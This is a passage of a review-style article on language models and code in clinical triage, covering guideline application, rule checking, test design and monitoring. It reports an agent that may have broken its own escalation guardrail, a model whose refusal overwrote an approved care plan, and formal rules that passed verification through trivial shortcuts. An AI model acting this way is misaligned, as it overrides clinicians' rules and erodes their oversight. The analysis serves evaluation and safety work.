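3. Code checks the entry conditions of nine treatment situations in a fixed order, and stops at "postoperative adjuvant" (treatment after surgery to stop the cancer from returning).
4. The model writes a plan from the part of the guideline for that situation. It recommends the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's own clinician did.

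Two other systems went wrong at different points. LCAgent, which also uses rules to choose the treatment situation, missed the positive lymph node when it read the case and so recorded the wrong stage. MedAgents, in which several copies of a model discuss the case, never applied a rule or settled on a treatment situation, and it suggested chemotherapy or any drug that targets EGFR.

MedDEx with Qwen3-8B scored 96.3% for agreement with the guideline's conclusions on the MEGA-CDP cases. The best alternative in which the model applied the guideline itself scored 83.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 92.2% and 75.0%. This measure gives partial credit and is more lenient than the one Chen and colleagues used. Qwen3-8B on its own scored 83.2% for agreement here, but 60.9% for accuracy in their study of the same cases.

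The comparison also favours code because MedDEx's rules fit the test cases better than rules that a hospital wrote from a guideline's prose would fit real patients. Lu and colleagues compiled the rules from the benchmark's decision trees, and GPT-5.2 had written each case by following a path through one of those trees. The other systems had the same guideline knowledge as MedDEx.

On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice test based on cancer guidelines, code brought almost no benefit. MedDEx scored 69.7% and the best alternative 69.4%. The rules often left several answers open, and code can't settle what the guideline's text leaves open, so the model had to choose between them.

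The most informative test gave the model and the code identical facts from the records of real lung cancer patients. The task was to choose each patient's treatment situation, and the reference was the situation implied by the clinician's written plan. The last column groups similar situations.

| Who chose the situation | Exact match with the clinician | Match on the broader group |
|---|---|---|
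| Model with a list of the situations | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Model with the rules for entering each situation | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| The same, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Code | 79.9% | 94.2% |

In the table, code matched the clinicians in 79.9% of cases and the model matched them in 59.5%, so the two must have chosen different situations in at least 20.4% of cases. Code always applies the rules as written, so in each of those cases the model failed to apply the rules, even though it had the rules and the same facts as the code. Neither 59.5% nor 79.9% is a rate of adherence, because clinicians do not always follow the guideline.

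The failure looks milder in the last column because, once the model reasoned step by step, it chose the right broader group as often as code did. Its remaining errors confused similar situations. Most of them concerned patients whose cancer had spread, for whom the order of the checks matters most. The rules require checking mutations and earlier treatment before counting the places the cancer has reached. For these patients, code matched the clinicians in 86.8% of cases, while the best version of the model matched them in 52.1%. Triage levels are also ordered, so a model that applies a triage standard by itself might similarly confuse adjacent levels.

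Worked examples made the model worse at choosing the exact option, even though Lu and colleagues had labelled them with the code's own decisions. Forcing the model to answer from the permitted list without reasoning first was worse still, at 12.0%. A fixed list stops a model from inventing an option, but the model should reason before choosing from it.

Misread facts hurt performance even more than unapplied rules did. In another experiment, the researchers kept the code the same but gave it worse inputs. The code chose the same situation as the clinician in 67.0% of cases with the full system's inputs, but in only 24.7% with a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model.

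The effect on the final treatment plans was in the same direction. When the model, rather than the code, chose the situation, agreement with the clinicians' plans fell by 4.7 points. When the system chose no situation and gave the model the text for all nine, agreement fell by 15.7 points. As in the Gemini study, the model did worse when it had more text than it needed.

The models in these experiments were all very small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Stronger models would probably misapply fewer rules, so the advantage of code may shrink. There is a hint of this in the telephone triage results, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 when it read the chosen guideline and 0.95 when code applied it. Stronger models would also misread fewer facts, and it is unclear which kind of error would decline faster.

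### An option the hospital does not have

Hospitals mostly want to know whether a model will follow their own policy. Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026) tested this at one institution in *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*. They used 31 chest pain cases, 21 real and 10 invented to be borderline. Each case needed one of five dispositions: discharge, observation, an ordinary ward, a bed with continuous heart monitoring (telemetry), and intensive care or the cardiac catheter laboratory.

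An emergency physician applied the hospital's chest pain policy to every case, and these decisions were the reference standard. A second emergency physician agreed on 30 of the 31 cases. The study uses Gwet's AC2 to measure agreement. Like kappa, AC2 corrects for chance agreement, but it is less sensitive to how the cases are spread across the categories. Its values should not be compared with kappa values from other studies.

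| Who decided | Agreement with the first physician (AC2) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second physician | 0.98 | 0.95–1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 without the policy | 0.31 | 0.10–0.52 |
| Model with the policy, all cases in one batch | 0.45 | |
| OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers from medical literature | 0.49 | |
| Model with the policy, one case at a time | 0.53 | 0.39–0.68 |

The researchers tried three ways of supplying the policy together with the 2021 national chest pain guideline. The table shows the best and the worst. Even the best scored far below the second physician. The policy probably helped, but with only 31 cases the intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

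Vague wording is a poor explanation for the models' departures from this policy. The two physicians who applied it agreed much more often than the two who each applied Sentinel's severity definitions to the same reading. The physicians who applied the policy may have had another advantage over the models, though, because people who work in a hospital know which beds and services it has, even if the policy doesn't list them.

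The hospital's doctors did not follow the policy perfectly either. For the 21 real patients, agreement between the first physician's reading of the policy and what happened was 0.81. This is a more realistic target for a model than 0.98, but no model reached it.

Supplying the policy also changed the direction of the errors. Without it, GPT-5.5 over-triaged 22 patients, under-triaged 3, and matched the physician on 6. It chose telemetry or intensive care for 77% of patients, compared with 26% for the physician. The batch version with the policy and OpenEvidence both under-triaged more patients than they over-triaged (14 versus 6). A hospital that looked only at the agreement score would see it improve from 0.31 to 0.45 and miss that the main risk had changed from crowded monitoring beds to patients with too little monitoring.

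Lutz and colleagues trace most of the remaining error to the models recommending an observation pathway, in which patients stay briefly for repeat tests. The hospital has no such pathway, so patients who should have had a monitored bed got a recommendation that staff couldn't carry out and that counted as less urgent than the correct one.

Whether the models invented the "observation" option depends on what their prompts contained. It is one of the five levels on the study's own scale, so if the prompts listed the scale, the models chose an option the researchers had given them. They may also have taken it from the national guideline, which was written for hospitals in general. In that case they followed one supplied document where it conflicted with another, and the prompt should have stated which took priority. OpenEvidence draws on medical literature and was less likely to have information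 about what this hospital offers, so its errors are weak evidence that it disregarded instructions.

Lutz and colleagues recommend limiting a model's output to the dispositions that exist locally. This is easy to do and would make the observation error impossible. But the model would have to choose another disposition for patients it would have assigned to observation, and it could send them to a telemetry bed or home. The hospital would need to rerun the cases with the shorter list to find out which.

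### Did Sentinel break its own guardrail?

Departures are hardest to establish when a consideration outside the standard decides the case. To guard against some of these, Sentinel's instructions prohibit it from escalating "solely" because of a lack of recent clinical contact, a long-standing uncontrolled disease, or a heavy burden of other illnesses without signs of acute instability.

Kim and colleagues attribute about 15 of the agent's 105 over-triaged readings to "clinical oversight gaps", which they describe as escalation when nobody had been in contact with a medically complex patient for weeks. These escalations sound very much like what the guardrail was meant to prevent. If all 15 were breaches, the agent would have broken the rule in about 3% of the 467 readings with a majority vote, and in about a seventh of the readings it over-triaged.

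But the label does not establish a single breach. It names a theme in the agent's reasoning, and a lack of contact could have played any of three roles:

| Role of the missing contact | Breach of the guardrail? |
|---|---|
| It was the only reason for escalating | Yes |
| It tipped the balance, together with other reasons | No, because it was not the sole reason |
| The agent mentioned it, but would have escalated anyway | No |

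The case of the 82-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 172/117 shows how hard it is to classify a real case. The agent judged the danger probable because of her very high diastolic pressure, a sudden drop in her pulse, her many illnesses and the absence of clinical oversight. The guardrail's list of reasons that are not enough includes the last two but not the first two. The reviewing physicians accepted the emergency rating mainly because of her blood pressure, so the rating could be defended without citing the lack of oversight. The agent may still have given that factor some weight, which the guardrail allows.

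In another case, the agent noted that nobody had contacted a 68-year-old patient for 13 days. The patient's blood pressure was 202/95, after an even higher reading, and most clinicians also chose "emergency". The agent mentions gaps in contact even when the reading is alarming enough by itself, so a mention is weak evidence that the gap determined its choice.

The word "solely" makes the guardrail very hard to break. Almost every patient in the programme has some other feature that an agent could cite, such as a slightly raised pulse, and even a weak extra reason satisfies the literal wording. The rule is also unclear about combinations. Suppose the agent escalates a patient whose reading is normal because the patient has many illnesses and has had no contact for three weeks. This doesn't break the rule as worded, since neither reason is the sole one, but it probably breaks the rule as intended,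 since the agent has cited two insufficient reasons and no sign that the patient is getting worse. The description of the 15 cases closely fits this combination.

The count is uncertain too. Language models assigned the labels, and physicians reviewed only the 17 largest disagreements, so they may never have checked most of the 15. The labels also cover only readings that the agent over-triaged, so the count excludes any breach in a case where clinicians chose the same level as the agent but for better reasons.

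Better wording would make future breaches easier to identify. The standard could, for example, read "Choose 'urgent' or 'emergency' only if the reading, the recent trend or a symptom shows acute instability. A lack of contact is never evidence of instability." A reviewer could then ask which sign of instability the agent had relied on and check it against the record. However, the agent could no longer escalate a frail patient for whom several small concerns add up, even though a good nurse sometimes would.

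## How can agreement between standard and behaviour be tested and maintained?

Precise wording makes a breach easier to spot and lets a computer check the rules for contradictions and gaps. This check should come before anyone gives the rules to a model, because a model cannot follow two rules that contradict each other, and testers cannot score it on a case the standard does not cover.

### Checking the rules themselves

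Suppose a service has three rules for breathless adults. In these rules, s is the patient's oxygen saturation as a whole-number percentage, c means the patient has chronic lung disease, and f means they have a fever.

| Rule | Condition | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s < 92 | Emergency department |
| 2 | c AND 88 ≤ s < 92 | See a doctor within 24 hours |
| 3 | s ≥ 92 AND NOT f | Home care |

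Each rule looks sensible alone. A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. If C1, C2 and C3 stand for the three conditions, three queries expose three faults:

| Query | Solver's answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| C1 AND C2 | Possible: lung disease, s = 90 | Contradiction between rules 1 and 2 |
| NOT C1 AND NOT C2 AND NOT C3 | Possible: fever, s = 95 | Gap, because no rule applies |
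| C2 AND NOT C1 | Impossible | Rule 2 is unreachable if the first matching rule wins |

Applying only the first rule that matches, as telephone protocols do, removes the contradiction but leaves rule 2 with no effect. Two changes repair the rule set: moving rule 2 to the top, and adding a fourth rule that sends feverish patients with a saturation of 92% or more to a doctor within 24 hours. A clinician has to decide whether a lung patient with a saturation of 90% belongs in the emergency department, because the solver cannot determine this.

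A person can check three rules without a solver, but TRACE's 231 rules form 26,565 pairs. A solver also needs conditions with defined values, such as "s < 92". It can't work with "high-risk situation", so it is of little use for Sentinel's page of severity definitions.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared a solver with other ways of finding faults in 832 synthetic clinical rule sets, 612 of which broke a stated safety property. One property was that marking a critical fact as unknown must never lower a patient's urgency. A standard that counts unmentioned findings as absent can easily break this property. The solver found all 612 faults with no false alarms, while testing each rule set on 1,000 random inputs found 569. Random testing does badly when many conditions have to coincide. For example, if a fault appears only when ten yes-or-no facts all take particular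 values, 1,000 random inputs miss it 38% of the time.

GPT-5.5 also found all 612 faults, although the researchers had expected the solver to do better. It took about 6 seconds per rule set, compared with 3 milliseconds for the solver. The solver returns a proof or a counterexample, while GPT-5.5's verdict on a new rule set comes with no guarantee. Three physicians who reviewed 30 of the rule sets found 16 of 20 faults by majority vote. For rule sets with a single decision, the researchers established the right answers by trying every possible input, which is a good alternative to a solver when a standard is small.

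They also encoded three published guidelines, with and without a deliberate error. When they left one blood-count criterion out of a guideline on feverish infants, the solver returned the case of a 22-day-old baby who would have been sent home under the faulty rules.

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If someone misreads a guideline and writes both the rules and the property from that misreading, the proof can succeed even though both are wrong. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) found that when language models write formal versions of the criteria for joining clinical trials, those versions can pass a verifier through trivial shortcuts. In triage, for example, a rule whose condition can never be true would pass a check that it never sends a sick patient home, because the rule never applies. One safeguard is to break a rule on purpose and confirm that the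 check then fails.

Solver checks are fast enough to repeat after every edit. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule base for screening a mental-health chatbot's replies. Rechecking it after a revision takes seconds. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled the rules, which depend on sixteen facts. A solver proved seven properties of the rules, and a separate program tried all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

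### Conflicts between guidelines

Contradictions are more likely when a hospital combines guidelines from different medical societies. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) used a language model to translate 12 Chinese guidelines into formal rules. The guidelines covered SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Xie and Du corrected the translations by hand, then used a solver to search for conflicting pairs.

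| Conflict | Patients the two rules cover | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same | 37 | Continue the drug on dialysis; stop it on dialysis |
| Implication | One group lies inside the other | 115 | Avoid metformin if kidney function is below 45; metformin is contraindicated below 30 |
| Local | The groups overlap | 2,442 | Recommend the drug in diabetes with kidney disease; it is contraindicated in symptomatic low blood pressure |

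Local conflicts make up 94% of these pairs, although the abstract gives 90.6%. The total probably overstates how much the rules conflict. Most doctors would let a contraindication override a recommendation, so the problem in the local example is more an unstated priority than a disagreement. The metformin rules differ only in strength.

Triage levels, unlike treatments, are ordered, so when two guidelines apply, the service can default to the more urgent disposition, as telephone nurses do with two protocols. This default resolves every conflict between levels but causes some over-triage. It would also override rule 2 in the example above, so an exception that lowers urgency needs an explicit priority.

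Finding conflicts without human help is less reliable. The model translated 80.1% of 565 rules correctly. Its most common error was losing context. For example, it turned a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) into a rule for everyone. The automated system still found 90% of the conflicts in a benchmark, while GPT-5 alone found 19%. However, Xie and Du built the benchmark by having experts correct the system's own output, so it may leave out conflicts the system missed.

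### Testing how the model reads a case

Sound rules still depend on a model that reads cases correctly. The tests below use the repaired standard for breathless adults.

| Test | Note | Correct disposition |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | Breathless, saturation 91%, no lung disease, no fever | Emergency department |
| Pair, number changed | The same, but saturation 92% | Home care |
| Pair, history changed | The same, but with chronic lung disease and saturation 91% | See a doctor within 24 hours |
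| Rewording | "Short of breath. Finger clip says ninety-one. Lungs normally fine, not feverish." | Emergency department |
| Repeat | The original note, ten times | Emergency department every time |

Janiszewski and colleagues used cases that each test one criterion. Such a case shows that the model can reach the right answer, but a model that sends every breathless adult to the emergency department would pass too. Testers should count a pair as passed only if both answers are right, so that such a model fails both pairs. Rewordings can change abbreviations, sentence order, or the patient's sex where no criterion mentions it. Somebody has to confirm that the new wording leaves the other facts unchanged.

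Detecting inconsistency takes many repeated runs, because a model that gets a case wrong 10% of the time will still pass ten runs in a row 35% of the time. Repeated runs also cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. Lyu and colleagues gave a language model the rules and asked it to judge chatbot replies directly. Its verdicts were identical in three runs, as expected with settings that allowed no randomness. But of 65 replies that already contained a crisis helpline or similar resource, it judged that 55 still needed one. When the researchers asked the same model only for the facts, it identified the resource in 54 of those 55. Testing the facts and the disposition separately reveals this kind of failure, which a single score for the final answer would hide.

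Tests can also contradict each other. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests for agents that call tools, uses a solver to compare the tests with a formal description of what each tool requires and changes. When the two conflict, the solver returns a sequence of tool calls that shows the conflict.

### Building cases from clauses

Writing thousands of cases by hand is slow, and a model that writes them freely may produce cases that don't match the rule they should test. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) generated 5,074 cases from the clauses of a written policy. They use "triage" in a different sense. The model being tested must decide whether Minnesota's rules require a hospital to report an incident, such as surgery on the wrong body part.

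Their basic unit is the clause card, which lists the conditions that decide the verdict, the concrete facts that make those conditions true or false, the verdict, and the clauses that support it. On a card for the breathless patient at 91%, the condition "saturation below 92%" would be true and "chronic lung disease with a saturation of at least 88%" would be false. The facts to fill in would be a saturation reading and a medical history, and the verdict would be the emergency department.

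Han and colleagues turn policy into cases in five steps:

1. A model drafts cards that cover every outcome of a clause without overlapping, and people correct them.
2. A model fills in the facts for a card, borrowing the setting from a real, anonymised Japanese incident report.
3. A verifier compares the facts with the card's conditions and returns them for revision if they don't fit.
4. A model writes the facts up as a story.
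5. Another model extracts the facts from the story, and a verifier compares them with the originals. Only matching cases enter the benchmark.

In some cases the researchers withhold a decisive fact, and the tested model can ask an information source for it. In others the facts are complete but the policy does not cover the situation or contradicts itself, so the right answer is "uncertain". Two patient safety experts agreed with the intended answer in 87 of 90 sampled cases. The table shows how often five of the 15 tested models gave the right verdict.

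| Model | Complete cases | Missing fact | Unclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% |

The best models score almost the same on complete cases but differ more in the other columns. GPT-5 called 72.4% of the unclear cases reportable. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, asked no questions in 99.7% of the cases with a missing fact. Models also sometimes gave the right verdict without citing the correct parts of the policy. GPT-5.5 was right in 94.6% of all cases, but its F1 score for these citations was only 74.3%.

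The last generation step discards stories that a model cannot read back correctly, so the remaining cases are probably easier than real notes. The experts also disagreed with 2 of the 30 complete cases they checked, so a one-point difference between models means little. The method still suits triage, because each criterion can have its own card and changing one condition produces a pair of cases.

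### How many cases are enough?

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. ALLMTS got about 5% of its 566 test cases wrong. If it had passed them all, its failure rate would probably be below 3/566, or about 0.5%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

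At Sentinel's price of $0.34 per reading, 30,000 runs would cost about $10,000. Having three clinicians judge each case would take 90,000 ratings, so cases built to have a known answer are appealing.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but generated cases often aren't. The 3,455 complete cases in PSEBench come from 146 cards. If every case were independent, a model that passed them all would have a failure rate below 0.09%. If cases from the same card always passed or failed together, the limit would be 3/146, or 2.1%. The true limit would lie between the two. It would also apply only to cases like those in the test. Most real callers have common complaints, so a set with one case per criterion does not give the failure rate among them.

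### What to rerun after a change

A test result belongs to one combination of model, prompt, data interface and standard. How much to repeat depends on which of them changed.

| Change | What to rerun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | All tests of how the model reads cases, and full cases from record to disposition | Any answer may change, though solver checks of the rules still hold |
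| Data interface | Full cases, starting from the raw records | A lost field can look like an absent finding |
| Standard applied by code | Solver checks of the whole set, reading tests for changed questions, and full cases with updated answers | A new rule can block or contradict an old one |
| Standard given as text | Everything | One edited sentence may affect how the model reads the others |

Lyu and colleagues measured the combined effect of writing the clinicians' decisions into the rules and rewording the prompt that extracts facts. On 500 borderline messages that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless, the system blocked or replaced 16.0% of replies, up from 6.0%, an increase of 50 replies. The new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50, and the reworded prompt for the rest. A solver could not have predicted this because it checks only the rules, not how the model interprets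 a message. Some of the blocked or replaced replies resulted from a policy of assuming the more dangerous answer whenever a fact is uncertain. The clinicians saw the figures and kept the policy.

A supplier can also replace the model without changing its name, leaving the hospital unaware that it needs to rerun its tests. On PSEBench, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by less than one point on complete cases but by almost 59 points on unclear ones. The newer model was better, but a hospital that tested only complete cases could miss a similarly large decline. The FDA's 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans covers changes that a manufacturer specifies in advance, so it does not cover silent updates.

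The best protection against changes in the model's behaviour is to fix its version. Lyu and colleagues used an open model pinned to an exact revision. A hospital that depends on a supplier's service can ask for notice of changes and run a fixed set of cases every night. If an update makes the model fail on 5% of such cases, a set of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If the model fails on 0.5%, the chance is only 39%.

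### Closing each failure with a fixed check

Tests written in advance cover only the failures someone anticipated. In early 2026, the developer of a six-agent system for clinical pharmacists kept an "escape register", a permanent list of failures that had got past the safeguards. Each entry recorded the failure's cause, and closed entries usually also recorded a fixed check meant to prevent it from recurring. By 29 March the list had 31 entries, 21 of them closed.

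One entry concerns an invented patient with a toxic level of digoxin, a heart drug, and matching symptoms. A language model meant to challenge the system's conclusions raised no objection in 6 of 16 runs. The developer added a rule in code that reads the patient's record directly and forces the highest urgency, whatever the models conclude.

Such patches can accumulate and start to interfere with each other, and the register supports this objection. A check for a dangerous drug interaction disappeared when the developer reorganised the code. In another case, a fallback for badly formatted output added its own warnings to a list of clinical problems. The system treated them as real problems and ordered a revision. The model refused, and its refusal overwrote an approved care plan of more than 91,000 characters.

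The documentation also defines the highest severity for warfarin, a blood thinner, in two contradictory ways, which a solver would detect immediately. A table requires a blood test showing too strong an effect, symptoms such as bleeding, and an interacting drug, but the pseudocode doesn't require the interacting drug. A bleeding patient with that test result who takes no other medication would therefore get the highest urgency under the pseudocode and possibly a lower one under the table.

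The urgency rules can only raise a level, so one rule can't lower a level that another has raised. But each added rule can also increase over-triage. The developer validated the system on four invented patients in 81 runs, which is far too few to measure this effect.

The register is still a good idea because it turns every known failure into a permanent test. But a patch, such as a line of code that forces maximum urgency for digoxin toxicity, is also a triage criterion. It belongs in the written standard, where clinicians can read it and a solver can compare it with the other rules.

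### Watching the live system

Once a system is in use, a service can have clinicians review a sample of its decisions. Random samples often miss rare errors. If one home-care disposition in 200 is dangerously low, a random sample of 200 home-care dispositions has a 37% chance of containing no such errors. Reviewing more of the least urgent dispositions helps, because they include the worst under-triage. But reviewers usually see the same note as the model, so they will miss a symptom that nobody wrote down.

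Override rates take almost no effort to collect and cover every case that staff handle. They miss errors that staff accept, and cases that no one looks at because the system sent the patient home. As with TRACE's unmarked flags, the lack of an override may mean that the nurse agreed or was too busy to respond. Counting upward and downward overrides separately at least shows whether staff are correcting under-triage or over-triage.

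The share of callers assigned to each triage level can reveal a sudden change within a day. Suppose a service takes 1,000 calls a day and normally sends 10% of callers to the emergency department. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 10 in either direction, so a day with 130 would stand out. This measure misses errors that cancel out. If the model starts sending 20 callers to the emergency department who don't need it and keeps away 20 who do, the total stays at 100.

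The mix also changes when the patients do, for example in a flu outbreak. The nightly set of fixed cases helps to distinguish a change in the system from a change in the patients. If the model's answers to those cases have also changed, the system is the more likely cause. If they have not, the callers may be sicker, or the fault may be in something the fixed cases do not cover, such as a new data feed.

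## What happens when a case does not fit the standard?

Some cases go wrong even when monitoring shows no change in the system. The record may lack a fact the standard depends on, the wording may be too vague to settle the case, or the standard may give a clear answer that is wrong for the patient.

### When facts are missing

Suppose a 61-year-old man phones about nausea and an aching jaw. The nurse asks about his stomach, teeth and temperature, but not chest symptoms. He doesn't mention that his chest feels tight, because he thinks he has a stomach bug. The nurse's note therefore contains nothing about chest pain.

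Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any finding the note does not mention as absent. It answers "no" to the question about chest pain, just as it would if the man had denied having any. If no other urgent question applies, he may stay at home while having a heart attack.

Assuming that unmentioned findings are absent is practical because a guideline can contain dozens of questions and nurses don't write down every normal finding. This assumption doesn't always lower the urgency. If a caller has vomited blood and the note doesn't mention the exception for a few red streaks, the system assumes the exception doesn't apply and keeps the urgent answer.

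Janiszewski and colleagues consider the assumption suitable for their own test notes, which contain enough detail to settle the decisive question. They also ran ALLMTS five times on each of two outside sets of vignettes, one previously used to test GPT-3 and the other to test online symptom checkers. In the table, under-triage includes cases where ALLMTS found no "yes" and returned no disposition.

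| Vignettes | Number | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the GPT-3 test | 43 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| From the symptom checker test | 37 | 58% | 29% | 13% |

ALLMTS was right on 95% of its own 566 cases. More than half of its errors on the GPT-3 vignettes were missing answers, so it gave a disposition that was too low in fewer than 5% of those cases. On the symptom checker vignettes, most errors were definite answers at the wrong level. These errors are more dangerous, because when an answer is missing, staff at least know that something is wrong.

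Clinical experts judged that the vignettes contained too little detail to reach a disposition without a clarifying question. Missing detail probably does not explain all the errors. Treating missing findings as absent mostly lowers urgency, but ALLMTS over-triaged a quarter of the GPT-3 vignettes. Some errors may come from converting between scales, or from vignette writers whose idea of the right level differed from the guidelines.

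A system could instead record each fact as present, absent or unknown. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this with six clinical scores on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. A model extracts the facts, and code works out which totals are still possible. On HEART, a score for chest pain, 0–3 points means low risk and 4–6 means moderate risk. Suppose the note supports 2 points but lacks the result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage that is worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be from 2 to 4, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the code requests the result. If the note supports 0 points, the code doesn't request the result because the total can't exceed 2 and the risk is low either way.

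| Method | Right risk category | Questions per case | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Ask about every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Let an agent (Claude Opus 5.5) decide what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

The 8.5% probably doesn't apply to real notes. Vera Zúñiga left facts out at random and selected cases so that half the notes didn't determine the category. Real nurses are more likely to leave out a normal finding than an alarming one, which makes the closed-world assumption safer in practice than in this test. But it is still risky, since the text of 584 published case reports determined the category in only 52% of them, and treating missing facts as normal gave the right category in only 69%.

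The same idea works for an ordered list of questions. Number the levels from 1 (most urgent) and let

j_yes = min { j : some answer at level j is "yes" }

j_open = min { j : some answer at level j is "yes" or "unknown" }

If j_yes and j_open are equal, no missing fact can change the disposition. Suppose that for the man with the aching jaw, the most urgent "yes" is at level 4 and chest pain, at level 1, is unknown. Then j_yes is 4 and j_open is 1, so the system should ask about chest pain. It doesn't need to ask about a rash, which is at level 5.

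This method is harder to apply to a long protocol than to a short score. If the protocol lists 30 questions above the right level and the note answers five, asking the other 25 amounts to repeating the nurse's interview. Such a system would therefore be more useful during the call than after it.

Recording "unknown" shows that information is missing, and a clarifying question can supply it if someone who knows the answer is available. When Vera Zúñiga's simulated clinician couldn't answer 10% of questions and got another 5% wrong, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 87.0%, mostly because the system could no longer settle on a category. Under-triage rose only from 0.1% to 0.3% because unsettled cases went into the highest category still possible, but this led to over-triage of roughly 10% to 13%. Referral to a nurse could avoid some of that over-triage, but it takes staff time and helps only if the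 nurse can contact or examine the patient. A service probably needs to record "unknown" first, then ask a question, then refer the case. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of ALLMTS with an "unknown" value that leads to a question or a referral, but have not yet evaluated it.

### When the wording is vague

Asking more questions doesn't help when people agree on the facts but disagree about what a word means. Suppose a caller rates her abdominal pain at 7 out of 10 and is talking normally. Code can store the answer to "Is the pain severe?", but a person or a model has to decide it. A hospital could define "severe" as 8 or more, which code can check, but then the answer depends on how patients rate their own pain, and two people with equally serious appendicitis may say 6 and 9. If the hospital defines it as "pain that prevents normal activities", someone still has to decide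 what counts as normal. "Possible immediate risk" is even vaguer, because almost any risk is possible.

Dutch out-of-hours services use the Netherlands Triage Standard, which is a good test of how much code can do about this. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* describes how a nurse picks one of 56 main complaints and answers roughly five questions, and software then generates the urgency level. The review *Aspects of triage for infants* reports a study in which 116 triage staff assessed 40 invented cases involving children. They matched an expert panel's urgency level 62.3% of the time, under-triaged 17.4% and over-triaged 20.2%. The software applies the same rules every time, so staff could reach different levels for the same child only by choosing a different complaint, giving different answers or overruling the result. Some of the mismatch with the panel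 may also come from the rules themselves.

Nurses who apply the Emergency Severity Index agree more closely, at least with colleagues in the same hospital. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* found a weighted kappa of 0.701 between nurses and an expert physician. It also cites a 1998 Boston study in which a researcher and the triage nurses chose the same level for 77% of patients and neighbouring levels for 22%. Telephone triage looks less safe. According to *Development and testing of the KERNset*, earlier research found that staff underestimated the urgency or the care needed in about 10% of contacts, and in about 50% when researchers posed as high-risk patients.

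*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), the largest study, compares triage levels with the care that patients went on to need in 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments. About a third of the levels were wrong, and the scale identified only 66% of critically ill patients. These figures do not measure how closely nurses followed the scale, because a nurse who applied it perfectly would still count as wrong if the patient later needed more care than anyone could have foreseen.

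A model that applies vague criteria faces the same difficulty as these nurses and the clinicians in the Sentinel study, who agreed on only 59.7% of readings. Han and colleagues say the model should ask for a missing fact but refer a question about unclear policy to a person. A triage service could have several clinicians rate the same borderline cases, rewrite the terms that led them to disagree, and refer to a person any cases on which they still disagree.

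### When the standard is wrong for the patient

A solver can detect conflicts between guidelines, but not that a rule is wrong for a particular person. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* describes chest pain as a challenge for telephone triage, especially when symptoms are atypical or the patient is supposedly at low risk. A standard written around typical symptoms will miss some of these patients even if everyone follows it exactly.

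Some patients can't name a symptom. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that triage systems fail the woman who says she is "just off", and worries that software will use a patient's ability to describe an illness in familiar terms as a stand-in for how much care she needs. If every question in a protocol names a symptom, she may answer "no" to all of them, and a service that treated this result as "home care" would send her home because she lacked the right words. ALLMTS found no "yes" in 9 of its 566 test cases (1.6%).

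Her record might still contain a warning. Basu, citing Sax and colleagues, reports that nurses under-triaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often, and patients on high-risk drugs 30% more often. An agent that reads the record could raise the urgency for such patients, but so could a written rule that moves anyone recently in intensive care up a level. Discretion is more useful for combinations of problems. Twenty risk factors form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for a committee to write a rule for each. A learned score could weigh these combinations without giving a language model any discretion, but only if its developers have data on enough similar patients.

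The argument for limiting discretion is that it brings back the inconsistency that standards exist to reduce. It may also bring back unfairness. The Emergency Severity Index leaves nurses to decide who is "high-risk", and Basu reports that they under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients. The figures don't show how much of that gap came from discretion, but bias can affect decisions more easily when a criterion is vague than when it is a number.

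Irrelevant remarks can also influence a model's judgment. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT Health was susceptible to social anchoring, in which other people's opinions of the symptoms affect the advice. If the daughter of the woman who feels "off" says her mother is "always like this", a model with discretion could move the woman down a level. A fixed rule can fail her too, but it fails every similar patient in the same way, so an editor can find and correct the fault.

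### Are models safe enough to triage alone?

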